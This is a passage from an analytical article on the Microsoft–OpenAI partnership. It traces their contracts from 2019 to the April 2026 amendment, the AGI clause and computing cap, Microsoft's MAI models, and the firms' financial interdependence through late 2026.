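Anthropic's position is the most surprising. In June, Suleyman said that Microsoft was paying Anthropic a lot of money and wanted to reduce and eventually eliminate that cost, IT之家 reported. But ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), a bulletin for administrators, says that Claude will turn on by default in Copilot on 9 December. This probably means that employees will be able to use Claude unless their administrator blocks it, not that Copilot will send every request to Anthropic.

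## What the OpenAI contract allowed Microsoft to build

As far as the public evidence shows, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI never stopped it from building its own speech and image models. Until 28 October 2025, the contract did bar Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself, and reportedly limited how much computing it could use to train a model. One of the three models in the April 2026 launch had already come out two months before these limits ended, so the new contract did not make that model possible. Much of the launch coverage mentioned the end of the limits alongside the models, which could give the impression that all three depended on it.

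### The agreements from 2019 to 2025

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, become its exclusive cloud provider and license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates wanted the company to spend the money on its own research instead. Court records examined by GeekWire show that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, chose OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

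The two companies revised the agreement several times. The table is based on their announcements, court records and a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

| Version | What Microsoft received | What Microsoft gave | Limits on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exclusive supply of OpenAI's cloud computing, a licence and a veto over major decisions | $1 billion | No rights to AGI |
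| March 2021 | A larger investment in OpenAI on amended terms | Up to $2 billion, and its sole control over selling the resulting technology | No rights to AGI |
| January 2023 | An exclusive licence, with a contract term ending in 2030 | $10 billion, and supercomputers for OpenAI to buy | No rights to AGI, no AGI work of its own and a cap on training |
| January 2025 | First refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity | Its exclusive right to supply that capacity | As before |
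| October 2025 | A licence through 2032, about 27 percent of OpenAI and freedom to pursue AGI | Its right of first refusal, and its approval of OpenAI's restructuring | A computing limit on AGI work that uses OpenAI's technology |

The ban on independent AGI work was in force when Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, according to Goldman and Kahn, but its starting date is uncertain. The table therefore lists it under the agreement that applied when he joined.

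Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was exclusive in the sense that no third company could get an equivalent one. But OpenAI kept the same rights for itself, and both companies could sell products based on the technology, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

Microsoft's veto came from the size of its investment. Major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. It had no seat on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI could not change its corporate structure without Microsoft's consent, which became important in 2025.

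Nadella knew that relying on OpenAI was risky. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the business. Nadella later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", GeekWire reported. IP, or intellectual property, here means the models and the methods behind them.

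Nadella also testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams got less computing power. Microsoft might therefore have built few large models in those years even without a contractual limit. It did develop some models, including the Turing family and the smaller Florence and Phi models.

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it could use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot and that OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could now look elsewhere for new computing capacity, mainly for research and training, but had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply it.

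### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so a lot of money depended on the definition. The 2019 contract described AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That wording is open to dispute because a model might write software better than most programmers but be unable to run a warehouse, and people could disagree about how much of the economy each kind of work represents.

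The 2023 agreement reportedly added a requirement that the system be able to generate the maximum returns owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* attributes this to a report by The Information. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

But to declare AGI, The Decoder reported, OpenAI only had to show that the system could earn the $100 billion, not that it already had, and Microsoft had to approve the method for working this out. OpenAI could therefore have tried to invoke the clause with a forecast, though Microsoft could have disputed the forecast's method.

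Accounts also differ on what Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI had declared AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, wrote that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become void. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that Microsoft could have kept using existing models but might have lost access to later ones. The second account fits the CMA's description better, because the regulator wrote that the contract excluded AGI technology from a licence that otherwise continued. Under those terms, Copilot could probably have kept running on the older GPT models while OpenAI's own products moved to much better technology.

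This was a serious risk for Microsoft because OpenAI's board could make the declaration alone. The contract also barred Microsoft from building AGI itself, which made the risk worse because Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's best models without having been free to develop a replacement.

### The bar on AGI work and the computing cap

News reports differ on what the contract barred Microsoft from doing. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI at all until 2030. Axios also described a general prohibition, as did Goldman and Kahn. TechRepublic described a narrower one, under which Microsoft could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI.

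The broader version is more likely. In the October 2025 announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". They would have had little reason to write this if Microsoft had already been free to pursue AGI with its own research.

The computing cap is less well documented. Goldman and Kahn reported that the contract limited the size of the models Microsoft could train, and Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. They gave no figure for the cap, and the CMA left many of the contract's details out of its published decision at the companies' request.

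Goldman and Kahn wrote that the cap was in FLOPS, which they defined as calculations per second, but they also called it a measure of the cumulative computing used in training. These are different quantities. Suppose that a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. In ten days the chips perform

1,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 864,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ calculations.

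The same chips perform ten times as many operations in 100 days as in 10, although the number per second stays the same. If the contract had capped only the rate, a company could still have trained a very large model by taking longer, so the contract probably limited the total number of operations.

Neither restriction is likely to have covered small speech and image models. MAI-Transcribe-1 converts speech to text and cannot do most economically valuable work. If speech research counted as AGI research because a future AGI would need to hear and speak, Microsoft could not have developed its older Azure speech services either. Axios reported that Microsoft had been developing image, voice and smaller language models while the bar was in force.

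If Microsoft kept to its contract, the computing cap must have been high enough for it to train MAI-1, the language model it announced in August 2025. Microsoft has not disclosed how much computing it used for MAI-Voice-1, but a speech model that runs on a single GPU would normally take far less computing to train than a general language model.

### The September memorandum and the October agreement

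By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. Microsoft could block this, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI also wanted to pay Microsoft less than the 20 percent of revenue it owed under the contract. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its licence beyond 2030, according to The Decoder.

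Two documents followed, and news coverage often confuses them. On 11 September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding (OpenAI, 2025). They had agreed on a direction but still had to negotiate a contract, and they disclosed no financial details (Fortune, 2025). On 28 October, they signed the definitive agreement and published its main terms. Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI dates from October, even if the companies had already discussed it in September.

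| | September memorandum | October agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Binding | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5 percent | About 27 percent |
| Terms public at the time | None | Main terms |

The stake in the memorandum became public later, through the court records. Microsoft sold no shares between the two dates, but its stake fell from 32.5 to 27 percent because OpenAI issued new shares to other investors. This implies that the new shares made up about 17 percent of the enlarged company (1 − 27/32.5). At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time, Microsoft's 27 percent was worth $135 billion, the figure in the announcement.

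The companies also had to agree on what Microsoft's old investment was worth, because the new agreement removed the cap on its returns. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft may have preferred a low valuation because a claim to a fixed amount of profit converts into a larger share of a cheaper company.

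Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could choose other suppliers without asking Microsoft first. OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services partly made up for this loss. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

The agreement also let OpenAI develop products with outside companies, release some models for anyone to download, and sell API access to American national security agencies on any cloud. Other API products developed with outside companies still had to run on Azure, but products without an API could run anywhere. The agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence.

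### What a declaration of AGI meant after October 2025

The October agreement kept the AGI clause but greatly reduced the risk it posed to Microsoft. Under the companies' text, OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. The panel could only confirm or reject OpenAI's declaration, although GeekWire described it as making the declaration itself.

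| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Continued through 2032, including for later models | Continued through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence, and OpenAI's API only on Azure | Ended | Continued |
| Access to OpenAI's research methods | Ended | Continued through 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ended | Continued |

The announcement defined research as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and models meant only for internal use or research. The definition excluded the architecture and parameters of other models and the code for running and fine-tuning them, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, for example, Microsoft could have kept running OpenAI's newest products in Copilot for several years, subject to safety conditions. But it would have lost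 access to the methods OpenAI was using to develop the next ones, and Amazon or Google could have started selling the same models.

The new computing limit also applied more narrowly than the old one. It applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. The companies described the limit as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft could train a model of any size from its own research. The limit implies that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own AGI work. If Microsoft trained the MAI models without that technology, as it says it did for its reasoning models, that was probably its choice rather than a contract requirement.

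### Whether the April models needed the new contract

Microsoft released MAI-Voice-1 two weeks before the memorandum that preceded the new contract, so the contract cannot have made that model possible. MAI-Transcribe-1 and MAI-Image-2 came later, but they are also specialised models of the kind Microsoft was already building under the old terms.

The better argument for the common claim is that once Microsoft was free to aim for the most capable systems, it had more reason to buy chips and hire researchers for Suleyman's division. This may have helped both MAI-Image-2, which Microsoft trained after the bar was lifted, and MAI-Transcribe-1, which it may have finished after that point. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that self-sufficiency had required significant investment in chips. However, that effort began well before the new contract.

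The contract may therefore have helped Microsoft finish the two newer models sooner or make them better, though there is no direct evidence of this. The contract matters much more for Microsoft's large text models. Nobody outside the two companies can say whether MAI-Base-2 would have exceeded the old cap, but Microsoft could hardly have planned a series of ever larger models with the cap in place.

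### The Amazon deals and the terms on 2 April 2026

OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement the same day that the licence, the revenue share and the process for verifying AGI had not changed. They added that Microsoft's share of revenue included income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies.

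The statement also distinguished Azure's rights from Amazon's. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no record of earlier requests. An app that uses one has to resend the relevant parts of a conversation with every new question.

Amazon's product was a "stateful" runtime environment, software that keeps track of an AI agent's work. If an agent booking business travel had to wait a day for a manager to approve a flight, for example, the environment would store the chosen flight and the pending approval. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, such an environment fell outside Microsoft's exclusive rights, but Azure would handle any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that came from the Amazon partnership. The booking agent could run on Amazon's cloud while some of its requests to the model went to Microsoft's.

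In the joint statement, Microsoft wrote that the contract had always allowed for partnerships like this and that it was "excited" to see the results. But Microsoft privately worried that OpenAI's plans to sell products through AWS might breach the Azure contract, according to a report by The Information relayed by The Decoder. Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly negotiated new terms for several weeks before the companies announced them on 27 April.

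Those talks may already have begun by 2 April, but the October agreement was still in force. Under it, Microsoft could develop AGI alone or with other partners, use OpenAI's models in its own products, and sell access to them on Azure, which had exclusive rights with few exceptions. None of the published terms prevented Microsoft from offering the same customers MAI models, including ones that competed directly with OpenAI's.

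## "Nothing's changing": the statement and the amendment of 27 April

Before the launch, Suleyman told VentureBeat that "Nothing's changing with the OpenAI partnership." He expected it to last "at least until 2032 and hopefully a lot longer" and called OpenAI a phenomenal partner. Twenty-five days after the models went on sale, the two companies announced an amended contract that ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology.

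### The statement in context

In VentureBeat's article, the remark follows Suleyman's account of the 2025 renegotiation, which had freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence on its own. Customers who had built applications on GPT models might have wondered whether Microsoft planned to abandon OpenAI, and Suleyman said it did not. He added that Foundry also sold Anthropic's Claude and described Microsoft as "a platform of platforms". On this account, MAI models add to the catalogue and need not replace other companies' models.

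Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models already ran through 2032 under the October 2025 terms, so the promise to that date was not new. The licence guarantees that Microsoft can use the models, but the two companies could honour it for years while cooperating less on everything else.

TechCrunch and The Next Web also reported that the partnership was continuing. Nadella promoted the transcription model on launch day, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have commented on the partnership that week. In their last joint statement about it, on 27 February, the companies had written that even the contract's definition of AGI "remains the same", as Willison recorded.

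OpenAI was less content in private. On 12 April, ten days after the launch, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent staff a memo about sales. She called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Quartz, which cited CNBC. Many of those businesses, she wrote, were on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

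### Three meanings of "unchanged"

If Suleyman meant the contract, he was right at the time. The October agreement was still in force, and the companies had confirmed its main terms five weeks earlier. However, OpenAI believed those terms allowed it to sell a new product through Amazon, and Microsoft disagreed.

He was also mostly right if he meant Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. Copilot still relied mainly on them to answer questions, and Foundry still sold them. Microsoft was moving some speech and image features to MAI models, but it had not disclosed how much of that work OpenAI's models had previously done.

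The statement was wrong if it meant that the two companies were not rivals, and it would have been wrong well before the launch. Microsoft started describing OpenAI as a competitor in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). The April models added to the competition. Developers who needed transcripts could now choose between MAI-Transcribe-1 and OpenAI's main transcription model at the same price, and Microsoft advertised its own as more accurate. Suleyman also told VentureBeat that Microsoft would produce a language model to compete with GPT.

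Microsoft can compete with OpenAI and still be its partner. It may sell its own models alongside OpenAI's and need both to offer customers a full range. But OpenAI would probably not agree that nothing changed when the MAI models launched.

### The amendment, term by term

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the new terms on 27 April 2026. This was at least the third revision of their contract since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

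| Term | Before 27 April | After 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure, with few exceptions | Any cloud, for all products |
| Azure's position | Only cloud for most API sales | Primary cloud partner, with new products first in most cases |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
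| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 percent of revenue, until experts verified AGI | 20 percent through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's shareholding | About 27 percent | No change announced |

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resold on Azure. The announcement did not give the rate Microsoft had been paying, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much this was worth.

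Money still flows the other way. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20 percent of its revenue, with a cap that the companies did not specify. News reports have since put the cap at $38 billion. If that figure is right and all of OpenAI's revenue counts, OpenAI would reach the cap after

$38 billion / 0.20 = $190 billion

of revenue, and the payments would then stop even if 2030 had not arrived.

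In February the companies confirmed that the 20 percent share also applied to OpenAI's income from partnerships with other cloud providers. The April announcement did not repeat this, but it kept "the same percentage". If the rule still applies, Microsoft receives $200,000 for every $1 million that OpenAI earns through Amazon, which partly offsets the loss of exclusivity.

The promise that new products will "ship first on Azure" is looser than the old exclusivity. The announcement did not state how long Azure's head start would last, and it made an exception for cases where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so a product that Microsoft could support but chose not to would still have to ship first on Azure. The companies more likely meant "cannot or chooses not to". *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their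 Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) paraphrases it that way.

Foley thought the amendment mostly gave Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening, since OpenAI had made cloud deals with Google in the summer of 2025 and Amazon in February. Wes Miller, her colleague at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, expected it to distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. David Berry, also at the firm, argued that Microsoft could now pick the best models from any developer, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers.

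Berry's point is persuasive for Microsoft's products but less so for Azure. Microsoft could already put Claude in Copilot, and did. But it gave up a reason for customers to choose Azure, which had been the only large cloud provider offering OpenAI's API.

### The end of the AGI clause

The announcement did not mention AGI, but it said that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison wrote that this was, as far as he could tell, a declaration that the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley read the phrase the same way.

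Before the amendment, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods. The amendment ended the exclusivity immediately, so a later declaration could not affect it. It also fixed the revenue share through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

The April announcement did not mention access to research methods, so that part of the clause may survive. It would matter to Suleyman's researchers, who could learn from those methods, but the clause no longer puts Microsoft's revenue at risk.

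Both companies gained some certainty. OpenAI could no longer escape its payments by declaring AGI, but it knew the most it would have to pay. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts on the company's earnings call two days later that the predictability of the revenue share was "a real positive for us".

### Whether the companies were already renegotiating on 2 April

Suleyman's statement is easier to defend if the talks that led to the amendment began after he made it. The published evidence shows that the companies were negotiating over a dispute by then, but it does not show that they were rewriting the whole contract.

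The dispute was about Amazon, which announced with OpenAI on 27 February that AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. BTW Media clarified that the $50 billion was Amazon's investment, though headlines often described it as the price of a cloud deal.

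Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. The dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS when its contract required customers to reach its models through Azure. Microsoft executives thought the plan was not feasible and would break the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper.

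Tanna (2026), in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, relayed that account for Reuters on 18 March, including the detail that the companies were already trying to settle the matter without going to court before Frontier's launch. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If it was correct, talks about the Amazon deal had begun at least 15 days before the MAI launch.

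The other evidence is a late-April report in The Information, where Aaron Holmes and Sri Muppidi wrote that Nadella and Altman had held a series of meetings "in recent weeks" because they disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Amazon arrangement. The outlet discussed the story on its podcast in *OpenAI-Microsoft's Averted Legal Battle, Google’s Pentagon Deal, Musk v Altman Opening Statements* (2026), dated 28 April. The meetings may or may not have begun before 2 April. Neither report gives a date for when the two chief executives moved from the Amazon dispute to the licence and the revenue share, and they could have settled the dispute with a much smaller change.

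One can read Suleyman's statement as being only about the launch, not the amendment. Putting three models on sale did not change the contract, and his one specific claim, that the partnership would last until at least 2032, was still consistent with the licence after 27 April. He was also in charge of building models while Nadella handled the negotiations, so he may not have known how far they had got.

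But he spoke of "the OpenAI partnership" as well as the launch, and his statement appeared two weeks after reports that Microsoft might sue OpenAI. A reader who relied on it would have thought the relationship was stable, when the companies were reportedly trying to keep their dispute out of court. A company planning its purchases of OpenAI models for the next year, for example, would have wanted to know that it might soon be able to buy them from Amazon.

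The statement was accurate about the effect of the launch but a poor guide to the partnership as a whole. There is no evidence that Suleyman meant to mislead, and executives rarely discuss a contract dispute in public while trying to settle it. Still, much of the launch coverage gave the remark too much weight. Even if sincere, it could describe only the present, because the contract had already changed twice in the previous fifteen months.

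### Whether the MAI models caused the amendment

The amendment followed the launch so closely that the launch may appear to have caused it. On this reading, Microsoft no longer needed exclusive rights to OpenAI's models because it had shown that it could build its own.

Dresser's memo suggests that OpenAI wanted to reach customers on Amazon's cloud, a motive unrelated to Microsoft's speech and image models. Many large businesses already keep their data and software there, and using OpenAI's models through Azure means dealing with a second supplier. A bank on AWS, for example, would have to get another provider through its security review and send data between the two clouds. Dresser described demand since the Amazon partnership began as "frankly staggering". She was promoting a new sales channel to her own staff, so the phrase doesn't establish how large demand was, but the motive is believable.

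OpenAI also needed computing power and money. Foley reported that the company planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. OpenAI had been reducing its dependence on Azure for computing since January 2025, seven months before Microsoft released MAI-Voice-1. Amazon was also offering to invest several times as much as Microsoft had in total.

The order of events also does not fit the claim. The dispute over Amazon began in February, and the two sides were reportedly in talks by 18 March, when two of the three MAI models were not yet on general sale to developers and the third was not public. None of the terms announced in April concerned Microsoft's freedom to build models, which it had won the previous October.

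A weaker version of the claim may be true. Microsoft probably found it easier to give up exclusivity because it had other models to offer, including its own. Nadella came close to saying this on the April earnings call, when he attributed the new terms partly to both companies' growth and partly to customers' "different expectations in terms of their model diversity". In April, though, most of that diversity came from Anthropic and other outside developers. The three MAI models were not language models and would have given Nadella little to bargain with, although the language models Suleyman had promised might have given him more.

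The MAI models and OpenAI's deals with other clouds may also share an older cause. According to *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft*, an article in a technology newsletter, OpenAI's board alarmed Microsoft in November 2023 by abruptly dismissing Altman, whom it soon reinstated. Microsoft saw how much it depended on a company it did not control, so it set up its new AI division and became less willing to fund OpenAI, which sought other investors. If so, each company had been reducing its dependence on the other for more than two years, and both the launch and the amendment resulted from that.

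### The partnership from May to December

On the day of the announcement, Dresser wrote that OpenAI's products "will now be available across all clouds", as quoted in w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access, licensing, and revenue*. Amazon added GPT models to AWS the same week, according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*.

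Nadella told analysts that he felt "very good" about the new arrangement and gave three reasons. Microsoft could use OpenAI's frontier models royalty-free until 2032, and "we fully plan to exploit it". OpenAI was also a large customer, for ordinary computing as well as AI chips, and Microsoft owned part of the company. Nadella had given no such endorsement in the week of the launch, but he now described the partnership as having "evolved", which did not support the claim that nothing was changing.

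In June, Suleyman said in VentureBeat's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI to pursue superintelligence* (2026) that Microsoft had been "sort of set free from our contract with OpenAI" only about six months earlier. The date fits the October agreement, which was then seven months old. That agreement let Microsoft pursue superintelligence alone, which is how he finished the sentence. He cannot have meant the April amendment, which was only five weeks old. He also said in the interview that Microsoft had no urgent gap to fill because it already had OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of other models in Foundry.

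By then the press was writing about a break-up. Dellinger (2026) noted in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* that the companies "haven't officially broken up" but that the April terms allowed for new partners. On The Verge's *Decoder* podcast, the interviewer asked Suleyman whether Microsoft was showing off its independence like someone newly divorced. "Definitely not," he replied, adding that the companies would be partners "for years and years to come" (The Verge, *Microsoft swears its OpenAI breakup isn’t a messy divorce*, 2026). This claim was safer than his April one because it left room for the terms to change.

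The financial tie has become stronger since the amendment. According to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, Microsoft's annual report showed $24.1 billion in revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, for the year to 30 June 2026. The quarterly average was about $6 billion, but in the next quarter, July to September, the figure was $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, calculated that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

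These figures are revenue, not profit. Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity to serve OpenAI, and Prior pointed out that the company does not disclose its margin. Some of the revenue was also still uncollected at the end of June, when OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about as much as Microsoft's average quarterly revenue from OpenAI that year.

Such a large customer is also a risk. In August, Corden (2026) reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings, around 70 percent of the company's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Foley reported that Microsoft had disclosed $625 billion in unfulfilled cloud orders, 45 percent of them from OpenAI. That is about $281 billion from a company that was still planning how to become profitable.

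Microsoft also remains a large shareholder in OpenAI. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, its stake of about 27 percent was worth roughly $228 billion, up from $135 billion the previous October. The amendment may even have helped the stake's value, because Microsoft, as a part owner, benefits from anything OpenAI earns by selling through Amazon.

The two companies now compete more openly while doing more business with each other. In October and November, Suleyman compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models in public and in private. On 20 November, Microsoft added OpenAI's newest models to Copilot. Microsoft's income from AI depends on OpenAI. Even if Microsoft eventually replaced every OpenAI model in its own products, it would probably still receive most of the $10 billion a quarter, which OpenAI pays for computing power and as a share of revenue.
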